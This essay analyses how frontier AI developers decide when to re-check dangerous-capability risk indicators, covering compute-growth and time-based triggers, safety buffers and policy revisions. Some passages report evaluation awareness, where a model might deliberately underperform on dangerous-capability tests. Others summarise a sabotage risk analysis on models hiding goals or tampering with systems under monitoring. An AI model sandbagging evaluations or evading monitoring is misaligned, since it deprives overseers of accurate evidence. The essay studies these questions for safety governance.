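# When to re-validate the risk indicators of frontier AI: triggers and schedules

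## What a risk indicator is and how it becomes stale

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out serious cyberattacks, or taking over so much of AI research that progress becomes too fast for humans to supervise. Developers can't measure these dangers directly, so they use risk indicators. A risk indicator is a quantity, such as a test score or the result of a trial with experts, that developers take as a sign of how likely the model is to enable or cause severe harm. An indicator can be sound for one model and misleading for the next, so developers need rules for when to check it again. Several have included such rules in their published safety policies.

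### Why developers use indicators at all

In most fields, people can check an indicator of danger against what later happened. Aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour based on data and well-understood failure modes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of large AI developers, contrasts aviation with frontier AI, which has no comparable historical data and may fail in ways nobody has seen. Because AI catastrophes have almost never happened, a developer who has released ten models without one learns very little about whether an indicator score of 40% was safe, or whether 60% would be.

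Most developers have therefore settled on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they would regard the risk as unacceptable without extra safeguards. The Forum concedes that capability is only a proxy for risk. But capability is easier to measure than risk, and more closely related to harm than the amount of computing used in training.

One example of a risk indicator is a model's score on software tasks that would take a skilled person two to eight hours. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used such a score in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a public commitment on when to strengthen safeguards. A model crosses one of the policy's thresholds, AI R&D-4, if it could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. Because that is hard to test directly, Anthropic set an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range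 of two-to-eight-hour software tasks unaided. If a model failed to reach the checkpoint, Anthropic accepted that as enough to rule out the threshold.

Anyone who can do a junior researcher's whole job can do an afternoon's programming, so a model that fails at the programming cannot do the job. If it succeeds, it may or may not be able to do the job, and the score provides no further evidence either way.

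Because there are no outcomes to check this inference against, its validity has to rest on a threat model and expert judgement. A threat model describes who or what would do the harm, by what steps, and what currently stands in the way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Opus 4.6, includes a threat model for AI research in which automation could speed up progress until present methods of assessing and containing risk become unworkable. Experts then turn the threat model into a test. They pick the abilities whose absence blocks the harm, estimate how long each task would take a person, and decide what score should count as alarming. Anthropic set its threshold at half of the software tasks, although no record of automated laboratories existed on which to base it.

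Automated tests also depend on more thorough tests for their credibility. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes trials in which novices work through a simulated threat scenario with and without a model, and suggests using human trials to check whether the supposed bottlenecks are real. If the automated score has doubled but people in the trial do no better with the model than without it, the score is measuring something other than the danger. Developers often run a cheap, automated screening test first and use the result to decide whether they must run a full assessment, which needs experts and far more time.

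All of this assumes adequate elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A low score from a badly prompted model doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to testing models without the safety training that could hide their abilities, and to considering what a realistic attacker could add.

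The support for a risk indicator can be weak. For weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic says it has a limited understanding of the threat actors and of how a model's capabilities translate into real-world risk, partly because it lacks access to restricted information.

### Four acts that policies run together

Re-measurement means running an existing indicator again on a new or changed model. The model attempts the same software tasks and gets a score. Re-validation means checking again that the indicator still tracks the risk it stands for and that its threshold is still in the right place. In this example, that means checking whether scores on the tasks are still evidence about automated research, and whether half of the tasks is still the right threshold. Moving a threshold should follow from re-validation, but a developer can do it without re-validating. Re-approving a safeguard doesn't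 involve the indicator. It means judging again that a protection, such as the security around a model's weights, is still good enough.

In a biology trial for Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated an earlier measurement and changed its threshold at the same time. Experts with doctorate-level training wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus with the model's help, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 25%, or 4.5 failures, as an important signal of rising capability. It lowered this threshold to 10%, or 1.8 failures, citing further analysis and expert advice on the obstacles people face when carrying out a protocol in the physical world. A model therefore has to perform better than before to cross the threshold. The group averaged 6.6 failures, so Opus 4.6 would have crossed neither threshold. The results are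 also not directly comparable with earlier ones, because participants had three days, compared with four in the trial for Opus 4.5 and two in the trial for Opus 4.

In version 2.2, the acts are easy to confuse. A full assessment consists of new test results and a case that Anthropic has mapped the relevant threat models, which is a kind of re-validation. Approved safeguards are due for re-approval at least once a year. A company could truthfully report completing the yearly re-approval even if no one had asked whether the software score still indicated risk.

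### Five ways an indicator becomes stale

A stale indicator is one still in use although the evidence for its validity no longer applies. Nothing about the number need look wrong.

The most obvious cause is saturation, when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of public security challenges, when allowed 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that its benchmarks could no longer track progress in cyber capability. A test meant to rule out a danger stops being useful sooner, once models score above the threshold for ruling it out. Anthropic also calls this saturation.

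Elicitation that was adequate last year can be weak today, because people keep finding better ways to use a model. On one task, Opus 4.6 sped up low-level code 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and memory) and 427-fold with an experimental one.

Test items can also leak into the training data once the questions and answers are on the web, and the model may then recall answers it ought to work out. Anthropic reported 99.79% for Opus 4.6 on a 2025 mathematics competition and added that contamination may have inflated the score. The software example has the same problem because its tasks come from bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the fixes are there as well. Leaked items make a model look more capable than it is, which errs on the side of caution but can also make a rule-out test stop being useful too early.

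Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make its behaviour in tests unrepresentative of its behaviour elsewhere. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated, some kinds of misaligned behaviour rose modestly in the company's automated audits. A capability score could be too low if the model recognises a test for dangerous capabilities and underperforms on it.

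A risk indicator can become stale when the route to harm changes, even if its test still works as well as before. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, suggests that progress might accelerate enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis, even if humans kept choosing the research direction. A test of whether a model can replace a researcher outright would miss this acceleration.

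Drift is the general name for a gradual or sudden change in how an indicator behaves or in how it relates to the risk. Statisticians have methods for detecting some kinds of drift.

### How the tests for AI R&D-4 wore out

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had two sets of automated tests for the AI R&D-4 threshold. The first tested for a checkpoint, using 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs. Anthropic set the cutoff at half the problems solved, averaged over ten trials. It selected problems estimated to take more than one hour, so some may be easier than the two-to-eight-hour tasks they are meant to represent. The second set tested for the threshold itself, using harder research tasks built in-house.

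| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems (checkpoint) | 22.5 of 45 | 21.24, not reached |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100× | 190×; 427× with experimental scaffold |
| Time-series forecasting, hard variant | error of 5.3 or less | 5.86, not reached |
| Scaffolding a weaker model for a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
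| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 in two variants |
| Writing a compiler for a new language, complex tests | 90% | 65.83%, not reached |
| Second suite, scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.6124 |

Anthropic judged that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the threshold, and announced it would discontinue the first in-house suite, whose six tasks ranged from low-level code to the compiler. The tests had begun to lose their usefulness one model earlier, when Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on the second suite, just above the cutoff.

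Opus 4.6 beat most of the harder tests but narrowly missed the easier checkpoint, by 1.26 problems. On a literal reading of version 2.2, that was enough to rule out AI R&D-4. Anthropic did not use the score that way. It had already met the security standard that went with the checkpoint and begun testing for the full threshold, and it wrote that the model had roughly reached the lines for a straightforward rule-out. This was surely right, because such a mix of results gives little reason for comfort. But re-measurement alone would have ruled the threshold out, and people avoided that conclusion only by looking at the results together and no longer relying on the checkpoint score.

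The remaining evidence was mostly opinion. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether, with three months of better scaffolding and tools, Opus 4.6 would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could do so already. Anthropic then contacted the last five, reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and recorded the result as none out of 16. It had not decided beforehand what survey result would rule out the capability. Some firmer evidence came from records of internal use, where Anthropic found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed and that a junior researcher would have found straightforward.

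METR reviewed Anthropic's later use of the same survey, in the Risk Report of February 2026, and thought the survey could not support the conclusion. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as anything under 50%, so even if all the staff had chosen it, they could have meant a risk of 1% or 45%. Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, and one of the five never answered the question directly. METR's own trials with programmers also made it doubt that people are good at judging how AI affects their work. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own measurements of the model and on the lack of credible reports of automated research after months of public use. This evidence was not available before the release, when Anthropic needed the indicator.

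On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) maintained that Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but wrote that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Instead of relying on those assessments alone, it met the requirements its policy sets for models that do cross the threshold. Opus 4.6 already ran under the required security standard, so Anthropic only had to add a written case that it had identified the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and had reduced them to an acceptable level. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write such a case for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5.

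That document, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, examines whether the model would use its position inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, whereas the tests examined whether it could replace a researcher. Anthropic argues that models from its present training methods are unlikely to have coherent dangerous goals, that its alignment assessment found no evidence of any in Opus 4.6, and that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from such an assessment. It also argues that limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing monitoring. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) finds the evidence generally clear but identifies places where further analysis would help.

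The advantage of this approach is that the safeguards no longer depend on a borderline score. The score still matters, though, because the claim about limited planning rests partly on the model's limited capability in long software tasks, and the tests of that capability had just become stale. The argument also covers only harm from the model's own actions, so it does not address the danger that well-behaved models make research go too fast.

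Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, under which it publishes Risk Reports on all its deployed models. Anthropic later concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Comparing a new model with an earlier one takes little work and is often sound, but any errors in the earlier model's assessment carry over to the new one.

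### Trigger, schedule, backstop and buffer

In the AI R&D-4 case the people running the tests noticed the wear themselves. Rules about timing are for the occasions when nobody would.

A trigger is a condition that makes re-measurement or re-validation due. It might be a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure of model progress), a new training method, or release to a new group of users. A schedule sets the dates of checks in advance, such as every January and July, whatever else has happened. A backstop is the longest permitted interval between checks, after which a check is due even if no other trigger has been met. For example, a developer might re-measure the software score after every fourfold rise in effective compute (the trigger), and in any case within six months of the last check (the backstop).

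Between checks, the model or the ways of using it can improve without anyone measuring the gain. The safety buffer is the margin left for this progress between measured capability and the danger threshold. Let *s* be the measured score, *e* the amount by which better elicitation could raise it, *g* the expected gain before the next check, and *T* the threshold. The model stays below the threshold only while *s* + *e* + *g* < *T*. For the software problems, *s* was 21.24 and *T* was 22.5, which left 1.26 problems to cover both *e* and *g*. Elicitation gains can be large, since a better scaffold had more than doubled the result on the low-level code task.

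Setting the size of the buffer is an unsolved problem. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a sixfold scaling buffer. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that margin, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It dropped the figure from the policy and instead asked its testers for informal forecasts of how much results would rise with further training and elicitation before the next round.

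## Triggers based on growth in effective compute

A safety buffer has to cover the progress a model makes between checks, so a developer needs a unit for measuring that progress. Several developers chose effective compute. Under their trigger, the next full assessment is due once a model's effective compute exceeds that of the last fully assessed model by a fixed factor.

### What effective compute measures

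Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute usually makes a model better, and so do better algorithms. Effective compute measures the effect of both on one scale. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic defined an effective compute increase of *K* as an improvement in a pretrained model equivalent to multiplying the baseline model's training compute by *K*. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, before later training turns it into an assistant.

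Suppose a developer trains a new model with the same amount of compute as the old one but with better algorithms, and it performs as well as the old model would have with four times the compute. Effective compute has then grown fourfold.

The factor is always relative to an earlier model and a chosen measure of performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a study of how regulators can use compute, gives the example of a fourfold increase relative to the test loss of GPT-4. Test loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets related to its danger thresholds, such as coding and science, to track effective compute during pretraining. It called the method an open research question and kept the option of replacing the measure with a similar one.

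### How a score becomes a factor

The conversion depends on a scaling curve, which shows how performance changes with training compute when methods stay the same. The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow from the definition.

1. The developer trains several models of different sizes with the baseline model's methods, and records the compute and the loss of each.
2. It fits a curve through the results. Loss often falls as a power of compute, *L* = *aC*^(−*b*). Take *b* = 0.05.
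3. It measures the loss of the baseline model, 2.00, and of the new model, 1.866.
4. It reads the curve backwards to find how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach 1.866. The answer is *K* = (2.00 / 1.866)^(1/0.05), which is 4.

If the new model actually used twice the compute of the old one, better algorithms account for the remaining factor of two.

In this example, a fall in loss of less than 7% counts as a fourfold gain, so the result is very sensitive to the fitted curve. The same two losses would give a *K* of 5.7 if *b* were 0.04 and 3.2 if it were 0.06. Under a fourfold rule, a modest error in the curve determines whether the developer must do a full assessment.

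A developer can also estimate effective compute from a test score instead of the loss. It plots the score against compute for the old methods and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. This works well in the middle of the scale and badly near the top, where the curve is almost flat.

### The published spacings

OpenAI set the smallest compute interval between evaluations. Its December 2023 draft policy, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, committed the company to evaluating its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that in each round OpenAI would fine-tune the model for dangerous abilities, then test it with and without its safety mitigations.

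Anthropic's policy used a fourfold threshold for effective compute from its first version, in September 2023, through version 2.2. Under version 2.2, a model that was at least 4x ahead on automated tests in risk-relevant domains counted as "notably more capable" and needed a full assessment, ideally finished within about a month. Other models needed no further testing unless six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated or the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, asked for it.

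METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published policies. The passages it quotes on timing contain only one other growth factor, from Naver, a South Korean internet company. Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter for the risk of losing control of them, and sooner if performance has "increased six times". It is unclear what "performance" means here, since a model that answers 20% of questions correctly cannot improve its score sixfold. Naver adds that the amount of computing can indicate capability, so the rule probably refers to a sixfold increase in compute, but it doesn't make clear whether that includes better algorithms.

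Magic, a company that builds coding models, set a fixed score instead of a growth factor. If a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before training much further or releasing such a model. A fixed score is easier to check than a growth factor, but it determines only when serious testing starts, not when to repeat it.

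While effective compute grows 64-fold, a developer makes six checks under a twofold rule, three under a fourfold rule, and two under a sixfold rule. The rules also differ in where the counting starts. OpenAI's rule applied within a training run, so it required tests on an unfinished model. Anthropic counted from the last model that had a full assessment, which stops a developer from avoiding the trigger through a series of small releases. If each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the third reaches 3.4 times the baseline and can still go out under the old assessment, but the fourth reaches 5.1 times and passes the fourfold trigger.

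### How long a fourfold gain takes

If effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year, it takes ln *S* / ln *G* years to grow by a factor *S*. *G* is hard to estimate. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew 4.2x a year from about 2018 to May 2024, and that better algorithms were equivalent to another 2.8x a year. Heim and Koessler give a similar figure for compute, about 4x a year since 2010. Anthropic added an informal estimate of 3x a year for improvements made after pretraining, which brings the total to 35x. But its definition of effective compute covers only pretrained models, so the growth that counts toward the trigger is 4.2 × 2.8, or about 11.8x a year.

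The table shows how many months each spacing would last. The 9x row uses an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year. The 15x row uses a round number assumed for comparison.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Months to 2x | Months to 4x | Months to 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x (compute 3x, algorithms 3x) | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
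| 11.8x (compute 4.2x, algorithms 2.8x) | 3.4 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| 15x (compute 5x, algorithms 3x) | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 35x (as 11.8x, with 3x from post-training) | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 |

The interval depends on the logarithm of the growth rate, so it is not very sensitive to changes in that rate. Raising growth from 9x to 35x a year shortens the time to a fourfold gain by less than 40%. On Anthropic's figures for pretraining, a fourfold gain takes a little under seven months, so the six-month deadline would usually have arrived slightly earlier. The compute trigger mattered mainly when progress was faster than average.

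That can easily happen, because the average covers the whole field over several years, while a single developer progresses in steps. A company may gain almost nothing for eight months and then finish a training run that increases its effective compute eightfold. OpenAI's rule was meant for such runs, since it required tests along the way. However, most of the doublings come early in a run. If performance follows compute and the run ends at 8x the previous model, the tests fall at 2x, 4x and 8x, and half the training takes place between the last two.

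### Spacing and buffer depend on each other

The longer a developer waits between checks, the larger the margin it needs below the danger threshold. In units of effective compute the margin has to satisfy

*B* ≥ *S* × *D* × *E*

where *B* is the buffer, *S* the spacing between checks, *D* the growth while the assessment is under way, and *E* the gain from better elicitation and post-training before the next check. The terms multiply because each is a factor. With a fourfold spacing, a sixfold buffer leaves 6 / 4 = 1.5 for *D* and *E* together. A month of testing at 11.8x a year uses up 1.23 of that, leaving 1.22 for everything people learn to do with the model in the meantime. Anthropic's own informal estimate of 3x a year implies a gain of 1.7x from post-training in only six months.

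On these estimates, a sixfold buffer is too small when tests are spaced at fourfold increases in effective compute. It looks more adequate if the time between tests is also kept short. Anthropic's first policy limited the interval to three months, and the October 2024 revision that removed the buffer extended the limit to six months. If testing takes one month and effective compute grows 35x a year, the increase is 3.3x over four months, well within a sixfold buffer, but 8x over seven months. The longer interval would therefore have required a larger buffer.

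Anthropic said it dropped the figure because specific methods go out of date as research advances and because it could not confidently predict the right margin. The second reason describes the problem fairly. To build a sixfold buffer into a test, evaluators must know what a model will score when it has one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. That requires a scaling curve for the dangerous ability itself, and nobody can fit one through a point that no model has reached. A curve for loss cannot replace it, because the loss at which a model becomes dangerous is also unknown.

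Anthropic hoped to make the informal forecasts that replaced the buffer reliable enough to use in judgements about risk. If a model came out just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were in place. A tighter limit is sensible when nobody can measure the buffer, but the officer could choose not to set one.

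Google handles the same dependence without numbers. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets "alert thresholds" on its tests, meant to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next risk assessment. If progress speeds up so much that the buffer is no longer adequate, Google may use either of the two available remedies, testing more often (a smaller *S*) or moving the alert threshold (a larger *B*). Version 3.1 (2026) adds that when a model reaches an alert threshold but remains far from the dangerous level, and the risks remain acceptable, the response may include updating the threshold. Google would then have to check that the old threshold was in the wrong place, which is re-validation. The danger is that Google makes a habit of raising a threshold whenever a model crosses it.

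### The case for the trigger

The trigger's main advantage is that it follows the change it is meant to guard against. A model that nobody has altered stays at *K* = 1 and doesn't need rechecking, while a developer that makes two years of progress in one has to assess its models twice as often. Regulators have to keep revising a fixed threshold of raw compute, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler judge that effective compute would need fewer such updates than training compute, and that it tracks risk somewhat better.

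Developers can also plan for this trigger, because they know roughly how much compute the next run will use and can get some idea of the gain from new algorithms through small experiments. A run with three times the compute and a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain should reach about 4.5 times the effective compute, so the company can book its biology experts months ahead. The plan may be wrong, because *K* depends on how the finished model performs and, as Heim and Koessler point out, forecasts of performance are still unreliable.

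Outsiders can check part of the growth in effective compute. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning how the customer trained the model. If actual compute has grown fourfold and the algorithms are no worse, effective compute has grown at least fourfold, and an auditor can say that an assessment is due. If actual compute has only doubled, the auditor cannot rule out that an assessment is due, because the developer's private methods may have supplied the other factor of two. Publishing that factor could reveal algorithmic progress to competitors. For this reason, and because there is no standard way to measure effective compute, Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now. They consider it best suited to internal use by companies, which have the necessary data.

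### Gains made after pretraining

Anthropic's definition of effective compute concerns pretrained models, but much of what a model can do comes from later training and from the tools people give it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth a 5x to 20x increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model could gain the equivalent of more than two fourfold increases in effective compute without any change in its pretraining. Tracking the compute used for later training would not reveal this gain either, because fine-tuning usually took only around 1% of the pretraining compute in the cases they knew of in 2024, and about 14% in the largest case.

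Anthropic knew of this gap and added the six-month rule to cover it, explaining that it did not yet have a metric for these improvements. The rule works if the improvements arrive steadily, since at 3x a year they add up to only 1.7x in six months, well below the fourfold spacing. It fails if a single new method worth 5x arrives a month after the last assessment.

A better reply is that a developer could run the same automated tests on the finished model, with good tools, instead of only on the pretrained model, and convert the score in the usual way. The wording of version 2.2 allows this reading, since the rule refers to a model's performance on automated tests and only the footnote mentions pretraining. But the developer then has to decide which prompts and tools to allow, and each choice gives a different *K*. Heim and Koessler give this as one reason why statements about effective compute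 are hard to make reliable. The objection therefore rules out a trigger that measures only the pretrained model, but a developer can still use one that measures the finished model if it accepts losing some of the precision that made a number attractive.

### Sudden jumps in dangerous abilities

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on particular abilities can rise suddenly and unpredictably. Danger may therefore not rise as steadily as effective compute, which would weaken the case for re-validating each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor.

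A model's success rate on a multi-step attack can jump even when its skill at each step improves gradually. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole attack 11% of the time. At 95% a step, it completes the attack 60% of the time. An improvement of less than a fifth in per-step reliability therefore raises the success rate more than fivefold. If that improvement happens within one fourfold increase in effective compute, the developer goes from a reassuring assessment to an alarming one with none in between.

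A developer can measure the single steps of an attack as well as the whole, because performance on the steps improves more smoothly and gives earlier warning. This works when the developer knows the steps, which requires a correct threat model. The developer can also choose a smaller factor. A twofold rule halves the size of each logarithmic step and doubles the number of tests, but it still cannot guarantee a warning, because the factor needed depends on how steep the rise is, and nobody knows that in advance. Testing during the training run helps more, since the developer then learns of a jump before releasing the model.

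The trigger can still work despite the jump if *K* comes from tests of the relevant ability, because a sudden rise in the score will then produce a large *K* and lead to the full assessment. But a model below the line can still need attention. At 3.5x, it may already have passed the steep part on an ability that makes up only a small share of the weighted mix.

### Reading the trigger off stale tests

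The trigger in version 2.2 is meant to show when Anthropic's evidence about a model has become too old. But Anthropic uses automated tests to determine whether the trigger has been met, and those tests can also become outdated. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure used to estimate it.

Saturation does the most harm to estimates of *K*. If a fourfold increase in compute under the old methods triples the odds of a correct answer on a test, a model that scored 40% would rise to 67%, while one that scored 95% would rise only to 98.3%. The first gain is easy to detect. But on a test of 100 questions, chance alone moves a score of 95% by about two points in either direction, so the developer could easily mistake a true *K* of 4 for 2 or 8. A score of 100% can't rise any further. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, so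 a later model could be many times more capable without scoring noticeably better there. Saturation therefore makes the trigger least likely to fire when models are most capable.

Other faults can bias *K* in either direction. Leaked test questions make *K* too high, which only causes the assessment to take place early. A model that recognises the test and holds back makes *K* too low. Weak elicitation also makes *K* too low if testers prepared the baseline model more carefully than the new one. Heim and Koessler warn that companies could also game the measure to avoid an assessment, by choosing tests on which their models had improved little.

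A developer can avoid the circularity by using loss on unseen text instead of test scores. Loss does not saturate in the same way and is harder to manipulate, but it is further removed from the danger. Heim and Koessler point out that using loss makes effective compute about as good a proxy for risk as plain training compute, though it appears to be a better one. Anthropic's footnote, with its weighted mix of datasets, suggests loss, while the main text of the policy refers to automated tests, so it is not clear which of the two Anthropic would have used.

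Also in Anthropic's defence, the full assessment, once due, did include some re-validation. Besides mapping the threat models, the company had to check that test results reflected the model's abilities and not faults in the test design. But the stale screening test determines whether the full assessment takes place. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI refers to ensuring that "the scalable evaluations are measuring the right things", a check that has to happen whatever the score.

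A developer can avoid this circularity with fairly little effort by estimating *K* twice, once from the tests and once from what went into the model. The second estimate multiplies the growth in actual compute by the algorithmic gain found in small experiments. If compute tripled and the algorithmic gain was a factor of two, *K* should be near 6. If the tests then give 1.5, either the training went badly or the tests have stopped measuring progress, and the developer should find out which. Version 2.2 did not require this comparison. Without it, or some other evidence from outside the tests, growth in effective compute can trigger re-measurement but is a poor guide to when the tests themselves need re-validation.

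### From numbers to judgement

The large developers have since stopped using growth factors to decide when to reassess a model. Under version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, Google assesses the first external release of each new frontier model, and later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It checks for these by running automated benchmarks on candidate versions, for example after a pretraining or post-training run.

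Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps almost the same wording but narrows the trigger. A full assessment of a later version is now required only if Google also believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for regarding the risks as acceptable. Google now calls the preliminary check a "material capability change assessment" and runs it on versions of the model that have finished a post-training run. The check considers the model's origin, size, input types, and results on general benchmarks. Google may add lighter versions of its tests for dangerous abilities.

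The added condition is much closer to re-validation than a growth factor is, because it concerns whether the old argument for safety still holds rather than how much the model has changed. How large a gain an argument can withstand depends on how much margin it had. However, Google checks whether the argument holds only after it has found a material increase. The trigger would also miss an argument that fails because the threat has changed while the model has not.

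Anthropic's policy now mentions the fourfold rule only in its change log. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, the company publishes a risk analysis when it publicly releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy doesn't quantify "significantly". For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of the company finding that the model could pose risks of misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models already analysed. The policy still mentions growth in effective compute, but only in a footnote explaining what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed. In that footnote, the earlier example's growth of 9x a year becomes 81x.

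OpenAI moved in the same direction. The second version of its framework, as METR quotes it, covers every frontier model the company plans to release and smaller updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Amazon re-evaluates released models before major updates that could "meaningfully enhance" what they can do. Among the policies METR compared in December 2025, only Naver's and Anthropic's had a numerical growth rule, and Anthropic has since dropped its own.

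The new wording solves some of the problems with the old rule. It covers gains made after pretraining, requires no scaling curve, and allows a developer to act on a worrying result in one narrow area even when average performance has barely changed. A company that reads "material" strictly would probably catch more than the fourfold rule did.

It is no longer possible to say definitively that a check is overdue. Under version 2.2, a model at 4.1x needed a full assessment, and Anthropic could contest this only by disputing the measurement. Under the new rules, two careful people can disagree about whether the same benchmark results show a material increase, and the developer's view prevails. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, many small increases may also add up to a large one without any of them looking material. Google guards against this by comparing with the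 last version that had a full assessment, and Anthropic compares with every model it has analysed publicly, so both have kept the most useful part of the old rule.

A developer could still set a numerical minimum alongside its judgement. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in the passage METR quotes, lists training compute among the quantities that can define trigger points for lighter evaluations. The developer could count any fourfold increase in compute as material, regardless of benchmark results, and use judgement only for smaller increases. Outsiders could then check the fourfold cases. If the rule used actual rather than effective compute, it would still work once the benchmarks were saturated.

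## Triggers based on elapsed time

An elapsed-time trigger makes a check due once a set period has passed since the last one. It needs no scaling curve and no judgement about what counts as a material increase, and it still works when every benchmark is saturated. But time alone does not make an indicator outdated, and a developer that relies on this trigger has to assume that models, tools and threats will not change too much before the next check.

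### Three uses of the calendar

Developers can use elapsed time as a proxy for progress that nobody can measure, as Anthropic did with the six-month rule for fine-tuning and elicitation in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The six months are an estimate of how much better people have become at using the model, and that estimate can be too high or too low. For example, if nobody works on elicitation for half a year, there is little new to assess.

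A backstop interval applies even when the developer believes that nothing has changed, because that belief may be mistaken. Its length should therefore depend mainly on how long the developer could tolerate an unnoticed error.

A reporting schedule sets when a developer must tell others what it knows. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threat models, test results and safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risks. The policy sets no limit on the age of the test results, so Anthropic could meet the deadline with scores it had already published. A reporting schedule therefore does not guarantee that a developer repeats its tests, let alone re-validates its risk indicators.

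All of these rules need to specify exactly when the interval starts and ends. Suppose the interval is six months and a full assessment takes one month. If the interval runs from the end of one assessment to the start of the next, results arrive seven months apart. If the next assessment must be finished within the six months, testers have to begin it within five months of the last one ending. Anthropic's first policy was ambiguous on this point, which mattered as soon as a round of tests ran late.

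### Anthropic's cadence from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, allowed at most three months between evaluations. A year later, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and reported finishing its most recent round three days late. It said the delay had given its teams time to refine their elicitation and had improved the evaluations. The review also found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering, or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models as a result.

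In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. This is a serious objection to short intervals, because a team that reruns the same tests every quarter has little time to check whether they are still valid.

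The late round is weak evidence for doubling the interval, since a one-week grace period would have covered the delay. Anthropic could instead have kept a light check every three months and added a thorough one every six. The main reason for wanting a longer interval was to allow time for better methods, but Anthropic's changelog includes no commitment to use the time that way.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), released in February 2026, dropped the six-month rule for testing and introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months. Only the upper limit matters for safety, because an early report does no harm. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome the reports because they cover models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed. They also point out that Anthropic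 still judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

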